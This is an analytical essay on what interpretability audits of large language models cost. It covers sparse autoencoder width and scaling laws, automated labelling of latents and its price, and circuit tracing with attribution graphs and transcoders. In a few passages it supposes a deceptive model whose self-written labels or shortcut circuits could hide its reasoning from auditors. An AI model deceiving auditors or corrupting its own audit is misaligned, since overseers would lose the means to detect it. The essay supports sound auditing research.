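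With a dictionary at all 126 sites and one sparsity setting, the dictionaries would cost as much as training the model at about 6 million latents per site, around 45 times the 131,072 that Google DeepMind used. By the rule of thumb, dictionaries that wide have latents for concepts that appear more than about once in 6 million tokens. Google trained Gemma on 8 trillion tokens, so each of those concepts appeared more than a million times. Language models learn plenty from far fewer examples. Even if the rule's threshold, which comes from Sonnet, is off by a factor of a hundred for Gemma, a full catalogue made this way would cost more than training the model.

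The 2024 claim looks right for the methods it was about, but methods that need less compute could change that. Both teams proposed building the dictionary itself as a mixture of experts, so that only part of it runs on each token. The encoder would then no longer have to score every feature for every token, which is the step that limits how much compute sparse kernels can save. Templeton and colleagues also hoped to learn rare features from less text, but neither idea reduces the number of features to find.

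### Why a lower error is not the same as a better catalogue

All this assumes that the extra latents in a wider dictionary represent new concepts, which is partly true. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could do 61 simple classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment, and larger dictionaries generally did better on GPT-2 small. Templeton and colleagues found that their two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. But reconstruction error can fall without the dictionary becoming any more useful to an auditor.

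Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with only one latent active at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate latent for every possible activation, but it would be useless because it would be a list of activations with no structure. Ordinary dictionaries are far from this extreme, but the same effect makes comparisons between widths unfair. Picking 32 latents from a million conveys more information than picking 32 from a thousand, so a wider dictionary's error is lower partly because there are more latents to choose from.

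Evaluations designed to replace error as a measure of SAE quality also have weaknesses. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs kept close to their random starting point scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

A wide dictionary often splits one concept into several latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts, and the rest are sparser versions of latents in the smaller one.

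Splitting does not necessarily make audit costs grow faster as models get larger. If the share of new latents lost to splitting stayed at a third for every doubling, the number of distinct concepts would remain about two-thirds of the number of latents. Auditors would need 1.5 times as many latents as concepts, and about twice the compute they would need without splitting. This would raise the cost by the same factor at every model size. But the share may not stay constant, since splitting gets worse as dictionaries widen.

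Absorption is more worrying for safety. It happens when a latent for a general concept stops responding in cases that a narrower latent covers. For example, a latent for deception might stay at zero on fraudulent invoices because a separate latent covers them, and an auditor who watched only the deception latent would miss them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) includes a proof that training for sparsity rewards absorption when one feature always implies another, because the dictionary can then reconstruct both features perfectly with one active latent instead of two. More text doesn't reliably help. In the replay experiments, absorption got worse at two of the three widths tested as the number of unique activations grew.

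Some concepts vary continuously or form a cycle, like the days of the week. A model may represent such a concept as a curve or surface, called a feature manifold, which a dictionary of directions can only approximate. Each extra latent covers a smaller piece of the manifold and reduces the error a little. A dictionary could therefore use its latents to approximate one common manifold more finely, leaving none for rare concepts.

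Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this happens. They treat training as allocating latents to features to minimise total error, and they assume that the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each. The dictionary then learns features in order of frequency, as Templeton and colleagues observed, and n latents represent n features.

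If instead the features are manifolds, and the error on each one falls as (latents allocated to it)^−β, the result depends on which exponent is larger. When β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to n. When β is smaller, it grows only as

n^((1+β)/(1+α)),

so each widening buys fewer new features than the last. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. That one manifold took so many latents that a dictionary with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

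The total error follows a power law whether wider dictionaries are finding rarer and rarer features or mostly covering the same few manifolds, so a smooth curve like OpenAI's is consistent with either explanation.

Michaud and colleagues don't know which case real models fall into, because nobody has measured α or β for them. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds, the number of latents an SAE could use before the error levelled off depended on the manifold's shape. It was dozens for a circle and could be thousands for some other shapes. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the error levelled off early and the SAEs did not cover the manifold with latents. If features in real models vary in strength like this, the problem may be small.

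**Error that width doesn't remove.** Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of the activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Using the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, they fitted

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317.

The exponent is better than OpenAI's, but the floor on the unexplained share is high. A million latents leave 22 per cent unexplained, and a billion would leave 19 per cent. Those three percentage points would take at least 89,000 times as much compute, even if the amount of text only had to grow as n^0.65.

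About half of the leftover error was a linear function of the activation. The remainder, which the team called nonlinear error, stayed at about 12 per cent of the total variation while the dictionaries grew from 16,000 latents to a million. It seems to differ in kind from features that the dictionary has yet to learn, because new SAEs trained on it reconstructed it poorly and produced latents that were harder to interpret. Leaving it out still damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so auditors who double their budget will mostly improve their reading of text they could already interpret fairly well.

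The floor differs between layers, and so does the benefit of widening. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a law of the same form as OpenAI's to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 of the Gemma Scope dictionaries. The exponent for width peaked about five-sixths of the way through each model and was lower in the middle layers and the last few. Its peak was within about 0.03 of the 0.18 that OpenAI had found at the same relative depth in GPT-4, so OpenAI had measured a part of the model where widening works comparatively well. At an exponent of 0.18, halving the reducible error takes 46 times as many latents, and at 0.10 it would take about 1,000 times as many.

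Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the activations. To test this, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as dictionaries widened, and the curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat examples almost without error. In the Gemma models, these two properties predicted the exponents of layers left out of the fit better than depth alone did. Auditors could estimate both properties from 50,000 activations per layer and check which layers would justify a wider dictionary before training any. It is still unclear whether the remaining error would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary, because most layers had dictionaries of only two widths, and Google had trained the wider ones on more text.

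Matching the reconstruction error achieved on a smaller model is therefore a poor target for auditing a larger one. It could require an enormous dictionary without producing a more complete list of concepts.

### When the overhead ratio rises

Even without knowing how fast n must grow, one can work out how fast it would have to grow to make audits relatively more expensive. With three sites per layer and n left free, the earlier formula, for T tokens of dictionary text and D tokens of model training, reduces to

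overhead ratio ≈ nT / (2dD).

If a developer scales depth and width together, d grows as N^(1/3). A common rule for using training compute efficiently is to grow the training data in proportion to the model. If the developer follows it, the denominator grows as N^(4/3), and the ratio rises only if nT grows faster than N^(4/3).

The ratio stays constant when nT grows as N^(4/3), where n is the dictionary width and N is the model's parameter count. If T grows as n^0.65, nT grows as n^1.65, and the break-even point is where n grows as N^0.81. If T has to grow in proportion to n, nT grows as n², and the break-even point falls to N^0.67. A model with ten times the parameters could therefore have a dictionary 6.4 times as wide in the first case, or 4.6 times as wide in the second, before the ratio rose.

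The table gives the factor by which the ratio changes for models with ten and a hundred times the parameters. The last two columns are for a developer who enlarges the model without adding training data.

| Growth of latents (n) | Growth of dictionary text (T) | 10×, data grows with N | 100×, data grows with N | 10×, data fixed | 100×, data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
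| With activation width d | As n^0.65 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| With activation width d | With n | 0.22 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| With parameters N | As n^0.65 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 21 | 430 |
| With parameters N | With n | 4.6 | 22 | 46 | 2,200 |

All the rows assume the same number of sites per layer, ordinary SAEs and a model that isn't a mixture of experts.

If n grows only with the width of the activations and training data grows with the model, the compute needed for dictionaries becomes much smaller relative to the model's training compute. If n grows with N, the ratio rises, but fairly slowly. For Gemma 2 9B, the widest full set of dictionaries took 1.3 per cent of the model's training compute per sparsity setting. Applying the factors in the fourth row raises that to about 3 per cent for a model ten times larger and 6 per cent for one a hundred times larger. If the text used to train the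 dictionaries also grows in proportion to n, those figures rise to about 6 and 29 per cent.

With data fixed, the break-even exponents drop to 0.20 and 0.17, so almost any widening raises the ratio. In practice, developers fall between fixed data and the proportional rule, though some go past the rule. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on more than four times as much text as Google used for Gemma 2 9B, which is slightly larger.

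The largest figures in the table are the least plausible, because they require the larger model to learn concepts from far fewer examples unless its training data also grows. Suppose a model learns a concept once it has seen it M times. The rarest concept it knows then has a frequency of M/D, where D is the amount of training data, and by Templeton and colleagues' rule a full dictionary needs D/M latents. If D grows with model size N and M stays the same, the number of latents n also grows with N, which is the best argument for the fourth and fifth rows. But if D is fixed, n can grow tenfold only if the larger model learns each concept from a tenth as many examples. Larger models do learn from fewer examples, but probably not a tenth as many, and a growth factor of 430 or 2,200 would require the number to keep falling over a hundredfold increase in size.

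Feature manifolds could have the opposite effect and raise the ratio. If the number of features grows with N, α is 0.5 as in Michaud and colleagues' simulation, and β is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, then n must grow as N^1.36. With T growing as n^0.65 and training data growing with the model, the ratio would rise about 8-fold for a model ten times larger and 68-fold for one a hundred times larger.

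In the first row, auditors need only find latents for every concept that appears at least once in 10 million tokens. The rule of thumb then gives 10 million latents for a model of any size. The cost of each latent rises with d, but the cost of training the model rises far more, so the ratio for a model ten times larger falls to a twentieth of its earlier value. This assumes that the threshold found in Claude 3 Sonnet holds in larger models. The auditors would also miss any rarer concepts, including those that only the larger model learned.

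Google DeepMind's choices lie between these cases. From Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 3 27B, the widest dictionaries at every site doubled in width while the model roughly tripled in size, so n grew as about N^0.65. That exponent is below both break-even points, though only just below the stricter one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the team picked powers of two instead of solving for the width each model needed. The modest overhead ratios in published dictionary projects therefore reflect how many features researchers chose to look for, not how many there were to find.

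## Labelling millions or billions of latents

A complete catalogue needs a label for every latent, and people are far too slow to write them all. An expert in an experiment by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, 300 million latents would take about 9,000 working years. Language models therefore do nearly all the labelling, at a cost of

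latents × (tokens read and written per latent × price per token + cost of testing the label).

This formula doesn't include the size of the audited model, because the labeller reads passages of text, and the passages that activate a latent in a trillion-parameter model aren't longer than those from a small model.

### The labelling loop

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical labelling loop in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model forty passages of 32 tokens, with the activating words marked, and asked what the passages had in common. One latent responded to phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the Llama model described it as responding to words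 for directional movement or change, often a return.

In the original test of a label, called simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the latent will be on every token of some new passages. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues proposed two cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model decides whether a passage activates the latent, and in fuzzing, it decides whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate it. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

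The choice of passages affects the label. If the labeller gets only the passages that activate the latent most, it tends to write a narrow label that fails on weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activations can produce a label too vague to be useful. Recent pipelines add other evidence to try to improve the labels. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also tells the labeller which output words the latent makes more likely and how deep in the model the latent is. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds ten documents that don't activate the latent, to show the labeller what to exclude.

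### The price of a label since 2023

The loop dates from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and tested labels for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. OpenAI called the procedure "quite compute intensive" but gave no price. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each. Most of that was for testing, because simulating a latent on five passages took about 24,000 tokens of input, while writing its label took under 1,000.

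The price fell mainly because researchers found ways to use fewer tokens and smaller models. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) got better labels at much lower cost by laying out the prompt more naturally. EleutherAI's pipeline, which used detection and fuzzing instead of simulation, brought the estimate for 1.5 million latents down to $1,300, or about 0.09 cents each. Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, later estimated that writing labels, without testing them, cost $200 per million, or 0.02 cents each. That may be too low, since the forty passages alone would cost about 0.04 cents at the token price implied by their testing figures.

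The price of a simple label has hardly changed since then. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports about 0.02 cents per label with OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini and 0.3 cents with the larger GPT-4o. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) also measured 0.02 cents with GPT-4o mini in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*.

More careful labels cost far more. Choi and colleagues spent 4.6 cents per neuron on Llama 3.1 8B. They generated 25 candidate labels for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, and kept the candidates that scored best in simulation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent that proposes a label, writes passages that should and shouldn't activate the latent, runs them through the model and revises the label. The agent made 13 calls to GPT-4o mini per latent and cost 0.61 cents, 34 times as much as a single attempt. They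 project 12.4 cents with the much stronger GPT-5.4. The true cost could be nearer 40 cents, because their projection for GPT-4o mini was only 0.2 cents, about a third of the measured cost.

It's unclear how much better the agent's labels are. With the two stronger models that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried, a revised label ranked first for about 80 per cent of latents. But each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, a revised label ranked first for only 64 per cent of latents.

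### Why precision costs more to test than recall

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has perfect recall, because it covers every passage that activates the latent, but poor precision, because it also covers many that do not. An auditor who trusts it will investigate false alarms. The label "stop after don't" has perfect precision but poor recall, because it leaves out "stop" after "won't", so an auditor who trusts it will miss real cases.

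Testing recall takes little compute because the pipeline has already collected passages that activate the latent, and a few dozen give a reasonable estimate however rare the latent is. Testing precision requires passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent, and a random sample may contain none. EleutherAI's setup used only twenty random non-activating passages per latent. If one non-activating passage in a thousand contains "stop", the twenty have only a 2 per cent chance of including one, so the label "the word stop" would usually pass despite being too broad.

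The problem gets worse as latents activate more rarely. Paulo and colleagues put the share of passages that activate a given latent at less than 0.01 per cent. Suppose that a label covers all of those passages and wrongly covers 1 per cent of the rest. It would be 99.5 per cent accurate on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. On ordinary text, its precision would be about 1 per cent, meaning that only about one in a hundred of the passages it covered would activate the latent.

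Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000. For its label to have a precision of at least one half, the label must wrongly cover fewer than one passage in 10,000. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would have to check the label against about 30,000 non-activating passages and find no errors. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection costs about 0.6 cents per label for 100 passages, so 30,000 would cost about $1.80. If the latent were active on only one passage in a million, the test would need a hundred times as many passages and cost about $180.

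A cheaper way to find counterexamples is to take them from passages that activate latents with similar directions. EleutherAI tried this, though its results were preliminary. Such passages are good for exposing labels that are too broad, and rarer latents don't require more of them, but they can't show how often a label would be wrong on ordinary text. A text-similarity model could search for more candidates at about 0.05 cents per 100 passages, but its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.32.

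The labeller also has too few examples of rare latents. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the latents in one set of 131,000-latent dictionaries were never active. Collecting forty passages for a latent that is active once in a billion tokens would take 40 billion tokens. However, one run can collect passages for every latent, and auditors could save them while they train the dictionary.

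Even a high score may be weak evidence that a label is accurate. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents. The site had cropped most activating passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle word. A rule that ignored the label and answered yes whenever the middle word was marked achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen found no clear sign that these models had exploited the pattern, but had to reconstruct the markings from the site's code.

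Labels that predict activations may also be wrong about what the unit does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 neurons, and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied.

### Pricing 300 million labels

Auditors would need 300 million labels for a model with a hundred layers, three sites per layer and a million latents per site.

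Leading developers rarely publish what a training run costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Newer frontier runs have probably cost more, so comparing the cost of labelling with $100 million probably overstates how expensive labelling is relative to training a newer model.

| What auditors buy for each latent | Price each | Price for 300 million | Share of a $100 million run |
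|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a label, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $60,000 | 0.06% |
| Detection test on 100 passages, Llama 70B | $0.006 | $1.8 million | 1.8% |
| Label from an agent, GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $1.8 million | 1.8% |
| Best of 50 candidates, as in Choi and colleagues | $0.046 | $14 million | 14% |
| Label from an agent, GPT-5.4 (projected) | $0.124 | $37 million | 37% |
| Precision test on 30,000 random passages | $1.80 | $530 million | 530% |

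Human testing would cost even more than the figure in the last row. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of vision models, budgeted about $2.20 for paid raters to check one label for one neuron. At that rate, testing the labels here would cost $660 million.

The cheapest way to label latents costs far less than training the dictionaries that contain them. By the earlier formula, training million-latent dictionaries at 300 sites, on 16 billion tokens each, would take about 9 per cent of the compute used to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Only the expensive labelling options in the table would cost more than training the dictionaries.

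Labelling also scales better than dictionary training. Suppose that the number of latents per site grows in proportion to the model's parameters. A model ten times larger then has about 22 times as many latents in total, because it also has more layers. If its training data grows tenfold too, training costs a hundred times as much, and labelling's share of that cost falls to about a fifth of what it was. For a model a hundred times larger, the share falls to about a twentieth. (With training data fixed, the share would roughly double and quintuple instead.)

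The forecast changes if each label costs more in larger models. When auditors test precision on random text, the cost per label rises in proportion to the latent's rarity. If latents become ten times rarer in a model ten times larger, the share more than doubles, even with more training data. If both increase a hundredfold, the share rises almost fivefold.

### What could lower the bill

The clearest recent saving from cheaper tokens is in testing. Chen ran detection with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, for $58 per 100,000 latents, a tenth of Paulo and colleagues' estimate. With Jev, the 30,000-passage test would cost about 17 cents per latent, or $52 million for all 300 million. But Jev got only about 80 per cent of detection questions right, far too few to certify an error rate below one in 10,000.

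Prices for the most capable models have risen. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list GPT-5.4 at four times the price of GPT-4o per token. Cheaper chips would also make training cheaper, so the overhead ratio would stay the same. The ratio improves only when a smaller model becomes good enough to do the labelling.

**Labelling on demand.** Auditors could label a latent only when an investigation turns it up. EleutherAI did this for a published circuit, labelling only the latents in it. Labelling every latent active in a transcript would save less. If 100 latents are active per token at each of 300 sites, a 1,000-token transcript contains 30 million activations, though many are repeats. Auditors therefore have to pick out the latents that matter before labelling them. Labelling the 1,000 with the most influence on the output would cost $124 with the GPT-5.4 agent, and 10,000 such investigations would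 cost about $1.2 million.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system picks out latents by comparing activations on two groups of prompts, then screening the candidates with a language model. When it searched three layers of Gemma 2 2B for latents related to harmful content, four candidates passed the screening. The method works when auditors already have prompts that show the behaviour. It can't replace a labelled catalogue when the behaviour's trigger is unknown, because the relevant latents may never activate on the auditors' prompts.

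Filtering the whole catalogue in advance has a similar drawback. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. Judging 141 latents cost $28.76, or 20 cents each, partly because the judge wrote at length about ambiguous ones. Judging only latents that reappeared in independently trained dictionaries cut the cost per interpretable latent from $1.69 to $0.33. But this filter kept only 9 of the 17 interpretable latents, and training the extra dictionaries would probably have cost more than it saved at that scale.

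A developer that audits several versions of one model could reuse the old labels, since most latents seem to survive fine-tuning. *SharedSAE* (2026) goes further and trains one dictionary across four different models. Among the latents it kept for evaluation, a shared label scored about as well as labels from each model's own dictionary.

However, reusing old labels saves little when the labels are simple. Auditors would want to check that an old label still fits, and a detection test on 100 passages costs about 30 times as much as writing a new label. Reuse is worthwhile for labels that cost several cents each, as long as a quick test can catch those that no longer apply.

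### Can a weaker model label a stronger one?

The prices above assume that a small, cheap model can label a much larger one. If the labeller has to be as capable as the audited model, the audited model itself is the natural choice, and its compute cost is easy to work out. With about 2N operations to read or write a token and 6ND to train the model, the model's size cancels, leaving

overhead ratio ≈ (labels × tokens per label) / (3 × D).

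If the labeller is as large as the model being audited, producing 300 million labels at 1,000 tokens each takes 1 per cent of the compute used to train the model on 10 trillion tokens. Adding a detection test on 100 passages, at about 17,000 tokens per label, raises this to 18 per cent. If latents per site and training data both grow in proportion to the model's parameter count, the percentage roughly doubles for a model ten times larger. Whether labelling compute grows or shrinks relative to training compute therefore depends on whether weaker labellers are good enough.

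The argument for using weak labellers is that more capable ones have done only slightly better so far. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to a human's. Choi and colleagues' automated labels scored 0.61 in simulation, compared with 0.55 for their expert's. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter labeller that did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini it had learned from. But the labellers in these experiments were roughly as capable as the models they described, or more so. The results show that labelling a small model doesn't require a frontier model, but they don't show whether a small model can label a frontier model.

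A stronger model may hold concepts that a weaker labeller cannot describe. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that some neurons might represent concepts for which humans have no words. Its method also worked worse on larger models. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the scores as plummeting with the size of the model being explained. Paulo and colleagues give a reason to expect this. To predict when a latent will be active, the labeller has to approximate the computation that leads up to it, which may be hard if the audited model is doing something difficult.

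The fall in scores may have been due more to the early method than to the concepts. Choi and colleagues used better prompts and a specially trained simulator, and got much higher scores on Llama 3.1 8B than OpenAI had on GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues also found that scores stayed roughly constant with depth after the first few layers, even though deeper layers might be expected to hold harder concepts. They suggest that some latents are easier to label by their effects on the output. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had no simple pattern of inputs but made the model produce words about reputation. A labeller can notice such an effect without following the computation behind it, but must still be able to understand the output.

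Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, provide the most direct evidence that the choice of labeller matters. They fine-tuned several models to describe latents of Llama 3.1 8B from their directions, without any passages. A judge scored each description from 0 to 100 for agreement with an existing label. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 on its own latents, while the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B scored 64. The larger model's score rose to 74 after they trained a mapping between the two models' activations. Familiarity with the activations mattered more than general ability, so a small labeller with a good mapping might do well. But the existing labels came from ordinary automated labelling, so the experiment couldn't reveal concepts that ordinary labellers miss.

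Using a model to label its own latents would also be risky in a safety audit, because whatever made the model deceptive could affect its labels too. Auditors could have a second model test the labels, or start with a cheap labeller and pass the latents with low scores to a stronger one. At 12.4 cents each, sending 5 per cent of the 300 million latents to the GPT-5.4 agent would cost about $1.9 million. Rechecking only the latents with low scores would miss labels that are too broad, unless the auditors also paid to test precision. Such a label could name a familiar concept and fit every activating passage, even though the latent represents a narrower concept that the labeller couldn't recognise.

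## Tracing circuits, and the investigators' time it takes

If a latent labelled as deception is active while a model answers a question, an auditor still has to trace the circuit to learn what activated the latent and whether it affected the answer. Researchers have made the computation for tracing much cheaper since 2023, and it now costs less than paying people to read the results.

### Switching off one component at a time

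The simplest test is ablation, which means switching a component off to see what changes. Researchers run the model on a prompt, replace the output of one attention head or MLP with zero, and measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes. In activation patching, they instead replace the output with what the same component produced on a slightly different prompt, so that the rest of the model receives realistic values.

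Each test takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output), or about 2N operations per token. Testing m components on t tokens of prompts takes 2Nmt operations. Dividing by the training compute, 6ND, gives

overhead ratio ≈ mt / (3D).

Model size cancels out when the compute for testing is divided by the compute for training, but the number of tests grows with model size. Take a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, with 100 layers of 100 attention heads each, and a behaviour that auditors can trigger with 100 prompts of 50 tokens. Testing all 10,000 or so heads and MLPs takes about two millionths of the training compute. But a circuit also includes the connections between these components, and testing all of the roughly 50 million pairs takes about 0.8 per cent of the training compute for one behaviour. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so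 the problem is worse in deeper models.

Exhaustive testing becomes infeasible with dictionaries. If the model has 300 million latents, as in the labelling example, testing each of them once takes 5 per cent of the training compute, and testing every pair takes millions of times as much compute as training. Auditors can save a lot of compute by skipping latents that are inactive on their prompts. However, a longer prompt activates more latents and also increases the compute each test needs, so even testing each active latent once takes compute that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

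### Estimating all the effects at once

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. One backward pass through the model produces the gradient for every activation, so researchers can estimate the effect of every replacement without trying any of them:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient.

This method, attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, however many components the model has. A backward pass that skips the gradients for the weights takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is about 6N operations per token, the same as training the model on the prompts. For the 100 prompts above, ablating 10,000 components one by one would take over 3,000 times as much compute. The compute for attribution patching grows with the number of layers only because the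 model is larger, and it grows roughly in proportion to prompt length.

Gradient estimates are less accurate than switching a component off and measuring the effect, because a gradient describes a small change and switching it off is a large one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two gradient methods on 17 tasks, mostly in small synthetic models whose circuits were known in advance. The plain version got 3.6 connections wrong per task on average. A refinement that uses gradients from several points between the original and replacement values got 3.0 wrong.

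A wider dictionary creates more possible connections, though it doesn't require more passes. Two sites with a million latents each have a trillion possible connections between them, and each needs its own estimate.

### One graph for one prompt

Attribution graphs avoid most of this by including only the latents active on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder's latents and added the transcoder's errors back as fixed amounts, so the output stayed exactly the same. It also froze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. With these frozen, one latent's influence on another is the first latent's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and a backward pass from a latent gives the weights of everything that feeds into it.

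Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they found that latents for Dallas fed into latents for Texas, which promoted "Austin". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

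The number of backward passes equals the number of active latents, and each pass covers the whole prompt. If a latents are active per token, counting all layers, and the prompt has P tokens, the graph takes up to 2aNP² operations. (The true figure is lower, because the backward passes skip the MLPs.) The ratio for one graph is then

overhead ratio ≈ aP² / (3D).

In Ameisen and colleagues' work, on the order of a hundred latents were active per token. For a 50-token prompt and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, computing one graph takes less than a hundred-millionth of the training compute, and computing a million graphs takes about 0.8 per cent. A graph for a 1,000-token prompt would take 400 times as much compute as one for a 50-token prompt, which matters for models that reason over thousands of tokens.

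Auditors don't need the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes traced back from the output through only a set number of the latents that influenced it most. The computation then grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square. Even when they computed the whole graph, they pruned it before anyone examined it. Their default settings removed about 90 per cent of the nodes and all but one in 500 of the connections, while the explained share of the behaviour fell by only about 20 per cent.

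### Why cross-layer transcoders get expensive

The hundred active latents per token came from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). If researchers train a separate transcoder for each layer, each one tends to learn its own copy of any concept that persists through the model. On a prompt comparing Zagreb and Copenhagen, a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen. A CLT's latents also write to later layers, so a single latent can replace the chain. When each method used 10 million latents, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

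Writing to every later layer takes a lot of weights. With n latents at each of L layers and activations of d numbers, the encoders have ndL weights and the decoders have about ndL²/2. If F is the total number of latents, the rule of six operations per weight per token gives

CLT training ≈ 6Fd × (1 + L/2) × T.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The formula gives 7.1 × 10²¹. For a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, trained on 1 billion tokens, they estimated 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, and the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁰. Training the CLT would take 1.6 per cent of the compute used to train the 9B model, and 1.2 per cent for the 2B model.

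In a standard transformer with n = e × d, the overhead ratio comes to about

(eL / 24) × (T / D).

L remains in this ratio, whereas both L and d cancelled for per-layer dictionaries. If e and T/D stay the same, the ratio rises 2.2-fold for a model with ten times the parameters and 4.6-fold for one with a hundred times, because these larger models have more layers.

Sparse kernels like those McDougall and colleagues used can remove that growth, making the computation roughly linear in the number of layers. The weights still have to be stored, however. A CLT with a million latents at each of 100 layers, reading activations of 10,000 numbers, has about 50 trillion weights, roughly 400 times as many as the model it describes. McDougall's team split the decoders across many chips, which creates heavy traffic between them. Ameisen and colleagues expect the network to become the more likely bottleneck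 once kernels have reduced the arithmetic.

Google DeepMind trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It also trained networks that span four chosen layers, and a separate transcoder at every layer, for all five model sizes. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the per-layer transcoders for attribution graphs, and says circuit work can get very expensive on the bigger models, so users may want dictionaries with 16,000 latents instead of 262,000.

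Memory is probably part of the reason. By the dimensions given earlier, the wide transcoders for all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B have about 175 billion weights, more than six times as many as the model, while the narrow ones have 11 billion. The number of active latents also matters. The team released versions with about 10 and about 100 active per layer, or roughly 620 and 6,200 per token across the model. A million complete graphs of 50-token prompts would take up to 4 per cent of Gemma 3 27B's training compute with the sparser version and 37 per cent with the denser one.

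Per-layer transcoders may not be a poor substitute for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs as good or better for the same training compute, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises doubts about the short paths that make CLT graphs easy to read. In a toy model with a known circuit of several steps, a CLT could replace the steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence that this happens in real language models is only preliminary, but it would be a bad error in an audit, since the missing steps could be the model's reasoning about how to deceive someone.

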